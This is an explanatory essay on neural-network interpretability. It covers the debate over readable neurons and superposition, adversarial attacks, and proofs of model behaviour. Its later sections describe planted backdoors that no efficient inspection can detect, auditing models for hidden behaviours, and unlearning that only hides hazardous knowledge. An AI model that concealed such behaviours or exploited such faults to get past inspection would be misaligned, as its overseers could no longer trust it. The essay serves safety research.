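Casper and colleagues argue for more research that combines interpretability with adversarial attacks, because the most successful tools in their benchmark came from work on attacks. An explanation can suggest an attack, as the baseball and the word "meow" did, and the attack then tests the explanation. An attack finds a real failure, but people often can't describe it. One of Casper and colleagues' new tools tries to fix this. It starts with an artificial patch that fools the network, then searches a collection of natural pictures for those that produce similar activity inside the network. It pastes the closest matches into other photographs and keeps the ones that fool the network most reliably. This gives the auditor an ordinary object to look out for instead of an abstract pattern.

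## How much of a large network can be read, and whether that would be enough

The tools that have exposed hidden faults mostly examine one picture, one neuron or one comparison at a time. To know what a large network will do in general, researchers would need an account of all its parts and how they combine. For years, many researchers doubted that individual neurons had meanings worth recording.

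### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, the network that Carter and colleagues mapped with activation atlases.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars makes explanations ambiguous, because when it is active, a researcher can't tell which of the two the network has detected. If a later neuron takes input from ten neurons with two possible meanings each, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to interpret its combined input.

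Superposition seemed to explain the problem, and it implied that which features share a neuron may be nearly arbitrary. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to recover the features from the activity of the whole layer. Ideally, the autoencoder would list cat faces and car fronts as separate features, even if they shared a neuron.

Early attempts to interpret neurons directly had little success. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. That same year, OpenAI researchers could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure.

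Autoencoders have a drawback too, because researchers who use them study an imperfect copy of the network's activity. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activity with the best autoencoder's copy usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a mechanism through several layers requires several autoencoders, which may make the predictions even worse.

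### The cat and car neuron again

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned neurons because of a misreading. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and had helped publish the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1.

Under the new explanation, the cat and car neuron detects V shapes. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on the essay, says that a fox's pointed face, flames and the front of a car all activate it, while round objects such as balls and wheels lower its activation. Earlier visualisations made it look like an animal detector because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the program searching for the most activating image added whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team kept the search closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and looked at what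 makes its activation strongly negative.

In another famous example, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron retrieves it, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether something faces the camera and looks symmetrical.

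Most of InceptionV1's last layer had seemed unreadable. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller versions used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds.

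Cammarata also cut one of InceptionV1's earlier layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were readable but less specific. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If lack of space forces a network to mix unrelated features, the ten neurons should have responded to a jumble of them.

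This counts against arbitrary mixing in that layer, but less clearly against superposition in general. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when they were rare, and a network with common features dropped the less important ones. Curves occur in almost every photograph, so the toy models might not predict much overlap among curve features.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually spreads from one thing to related things during training. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone looking for a connection can link almost any two things by a chain like this. Cammarata's evidence is stronger than such a chain alone because it includes observations of neurons changing during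 training, but predicting what a neuron will extend to next would be a better test.

### Reading neurons in language models

A neuron in a modern language model can activate positively or negatively, and each sign, which Cammarata calls a pole, can have its own meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

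These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if only the strong responses count, and perhaps three if the weak ones count too. Cammarata gives this caveat and calls the percentages a rough guide.

Descriptions of a network also need testing, because a convincing one may not reflect anything the network has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that heatmaps, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that intervene on a network can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

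Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire tested neurons more formally the following month in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word).

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each input to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability given to the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. So on ordinary text, most of these neurons' influence comes from a small share of strong activations.

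They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Given a description, another model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
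- The agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy contrast, which makes the 95% figure less impressive. The figure also doesn't mean that 95% of predicted firings in everyday use would be real. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 out of a million passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag about 50,000. The simulation test is better evidence because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses.

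The agents also wrote text that strongly activated the neurons, which is good evidence because the descriptions had to work beyond the examples in the collection. But Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic and that their descriptions are most precise for the strongest activations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached similar conclusions by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They describe a neuron in a Llama model that helps produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron makes the same contribution to both answers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found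 that many neurons usually take part in recalling a fact, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

### A smaller share of a larger network

The Goodfire sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. The table gives the results for the models without experts.

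| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In each of these families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total grew 36-fold.

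The study also found that Goodfire's 7.8% understates how much of its model is in use, because Goodfire had left an always-active expert untouched. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer reduces the share needed to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model routes tokens to experts. A neuron that receives only a narrow range of tokens will look selective whatever it computes. inneratom-ai has not checked whether this applies to Goodfire's model and has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

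The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and even an approximate account of how it chooses one token involves more than a fifth of them. Individual neurons could still have describable functions, but a complete explanation would have to cover a very large number of them.

Other researchers criticised the claims made for Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, now at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found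 the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

All three responded before the technical paper appeared. Its experiments partly address the charge that this was only a hunch, but Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher could write an accurate sentence about nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons produce a proof or a lie. The linear model with a million coefficients was different because its parts add up and one formula covers every input. No such formula is known for combining neurons. Cammarata also says that some people have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of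 neurons matter.

Nanda had doubts about complete explanations before this dispute began. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving particular safety problems.

### What readable neurons would mean for superposition

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. If Cammarata is right, some of the best-known evidence that real networks use superposition no longer holds. Experiments on toy networks still show that overlapping features can make a network fragile, but not how often large networks have such features.

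Neurons that each have a single function can also overlap. In a language model, each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. A layer usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so these vectors must overlap, and the interference can connect neurons with unrelated functions.

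Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why such connections are easy to misread. Two parts of a model can have a strong connection that seems to have a purpose, even though they are never active together on ordinary text. Anthropic researchers had found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. Training is unlikely to remove a harmful connection that goes unused on ordinary text, but an attacker might find an input that uses it.

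Results from image networks suggest that readable neurons are not enough to make a network robust. Leiphone reports that more than 99% of the neurons in the last layer of ConvNeXt were also readable, yet ConvNeXt networks without adversarial training still fail under standard attacks. The fragility may come from overlap between features elsewhere in the network, or a neuron with one clear function may still react to a faint pattern in the pixels. Attacking the original and the retrained InceptionV1 in the same way would help show whether polysemantic neurons contribute to fragility.

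A correct description of how a network works can suggest a way to attack it. If a network relies on a V-shape detector to recognise cars, adding V shapes to a picture might mislead it. Adding a baseball to a picture of a whale exploited a detector of this kind in the same network, which then classified the whale as a shark.

### Describing typical behaviour and limiting all behaviour

A description of a neuron and a guarantee about a network are different kinds of claim. Let P be a source of ordinary inputs and X a stated set of possible inputs:

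- A description with error rate μ predicts correctly on a share 1 − μ of the inputs from P.
- A guarantee holds for every input in X, including those that P would almost never produce.

Goodfire's evidence is of the first kind, because it concerns average loss and accuracy on samples of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and "glitch tokens", which are rare pieces of text that make a model behave strangely. People most need predictions for these inputs, since they can usually find out how a model behaves on ordinary text by running it.

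Weak activations are a particular concern because their small effects can add up. For each token, Goodfire's test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 3,776 to zero. Suppose each of these weak activations can change the score of some output by 0.002. Changes with random signs would typically add up to about 0.12, which hardly matters, but an input that gave them all the same sign would bring the total to about 7.6, which could easily change the answer. Removing the weak activations while the network processes ordinary text would not reveal this danger.

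An attacker probably can't control thousands of activations so precisely with real words, and the calculation is not an estimate for this model. But there is some evidence from image networks that weak activity matters. When Amini and colleagues suppressed small variations in features, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by only 1.6 points, so weak activity was at most part of what those attacks exploited. To test this in a language model, a researcher could find inputs that cause a mistake, remove the weak activations and see whether the mistake remains.

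Unusual inputs can also produce strong activations in unfamiliar combinations. Goodfire's agents showed that text can push a neuron's activation beyond the range seen in 10 billion tokens, where a description of the neuron's usual effects may not apply. Cammarata's visualisations have a similar limit because the search stays close to real photographs. This shows more clearly what a neuron normally does, but an adversarial image may activate it in a way that no real photograph would.

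### Proofs built from explanations

An explanation of how a network works can be turned into a guarantee by using it in a mathematical proof. For example, a network might have two neurons that both compute ReLU(x), for an input x between 0 and 1, and an output that subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, and someone who notices that the neurons compute the same thing can prove it. A program that tracks only the range of each neuron, which is 0 to 1, can prove only that the output lies between −1 and 1.

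Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list. Four numbers with 64 possible values each give about 16.8 million lists, and the simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of them.

The researchers looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks worked. A network mostly gave more attention to larger numbers, then copied the number that received the most attention. A proof can therefore compare the attention given to different numbers and check how reliably the network copies each one, without going through every list. It must also allow for the worst possible effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

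Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more faithfully gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern that the researchers could describe. These errors largely cancel out in practice, but a proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst direction unless it can show otherwise. It cannot ignore that possibility, because an attacker looks for an input where the errors do add up.

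Later work extended the method to other small networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers on a clock face, and found that a layer of ReLU neurons approximates an integral. This let them put an upper limit on the layer's error without checking every input. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee, which suggests they were missing something important.

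A guarantee of 95% accuracy is an average over all possible inputs. The network can still fail on one input in twenty, and an attacker needs only one of those. Safety may require a stronger result, a proof that a certain failure never happens.

These methods are currently far from working on large language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to check individually, so any proof would have to rely on a short explanation. The Goodfire descriptions leave out 27% of the restorable damage even for strong activations, and a proof would have to assume the worst about whatever they leave out.

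It is also hard to state what the proof should establish, because "a harmless answer" has no exact definition, unlike "the largest number in the list". Even an exact definition can be the wrong one, as it was for the provably stable image networks that Tramèr and colleagues attacked.

Inspection also has a theoretical limit when the developer is dishonest. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe, someone who controls the training of some simple kinds of network can plant a fault that no efficient inspection can detect, even with full access to the weights.

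### What partial reading can do

One confirmed example is enough to show that a model has a harmful mechanism, but ruling such mechanisms out requires an account of everything the model might do. Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". Nanda does not expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks that helping with the systems that come before it would justify the investment.

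Neurons already seem to be useful in this more limited way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples but better than keyword searches, and they needed no training of their own.

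The same researchers examined "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and studying the neurons helped them see how. A developer who only asked the model questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.
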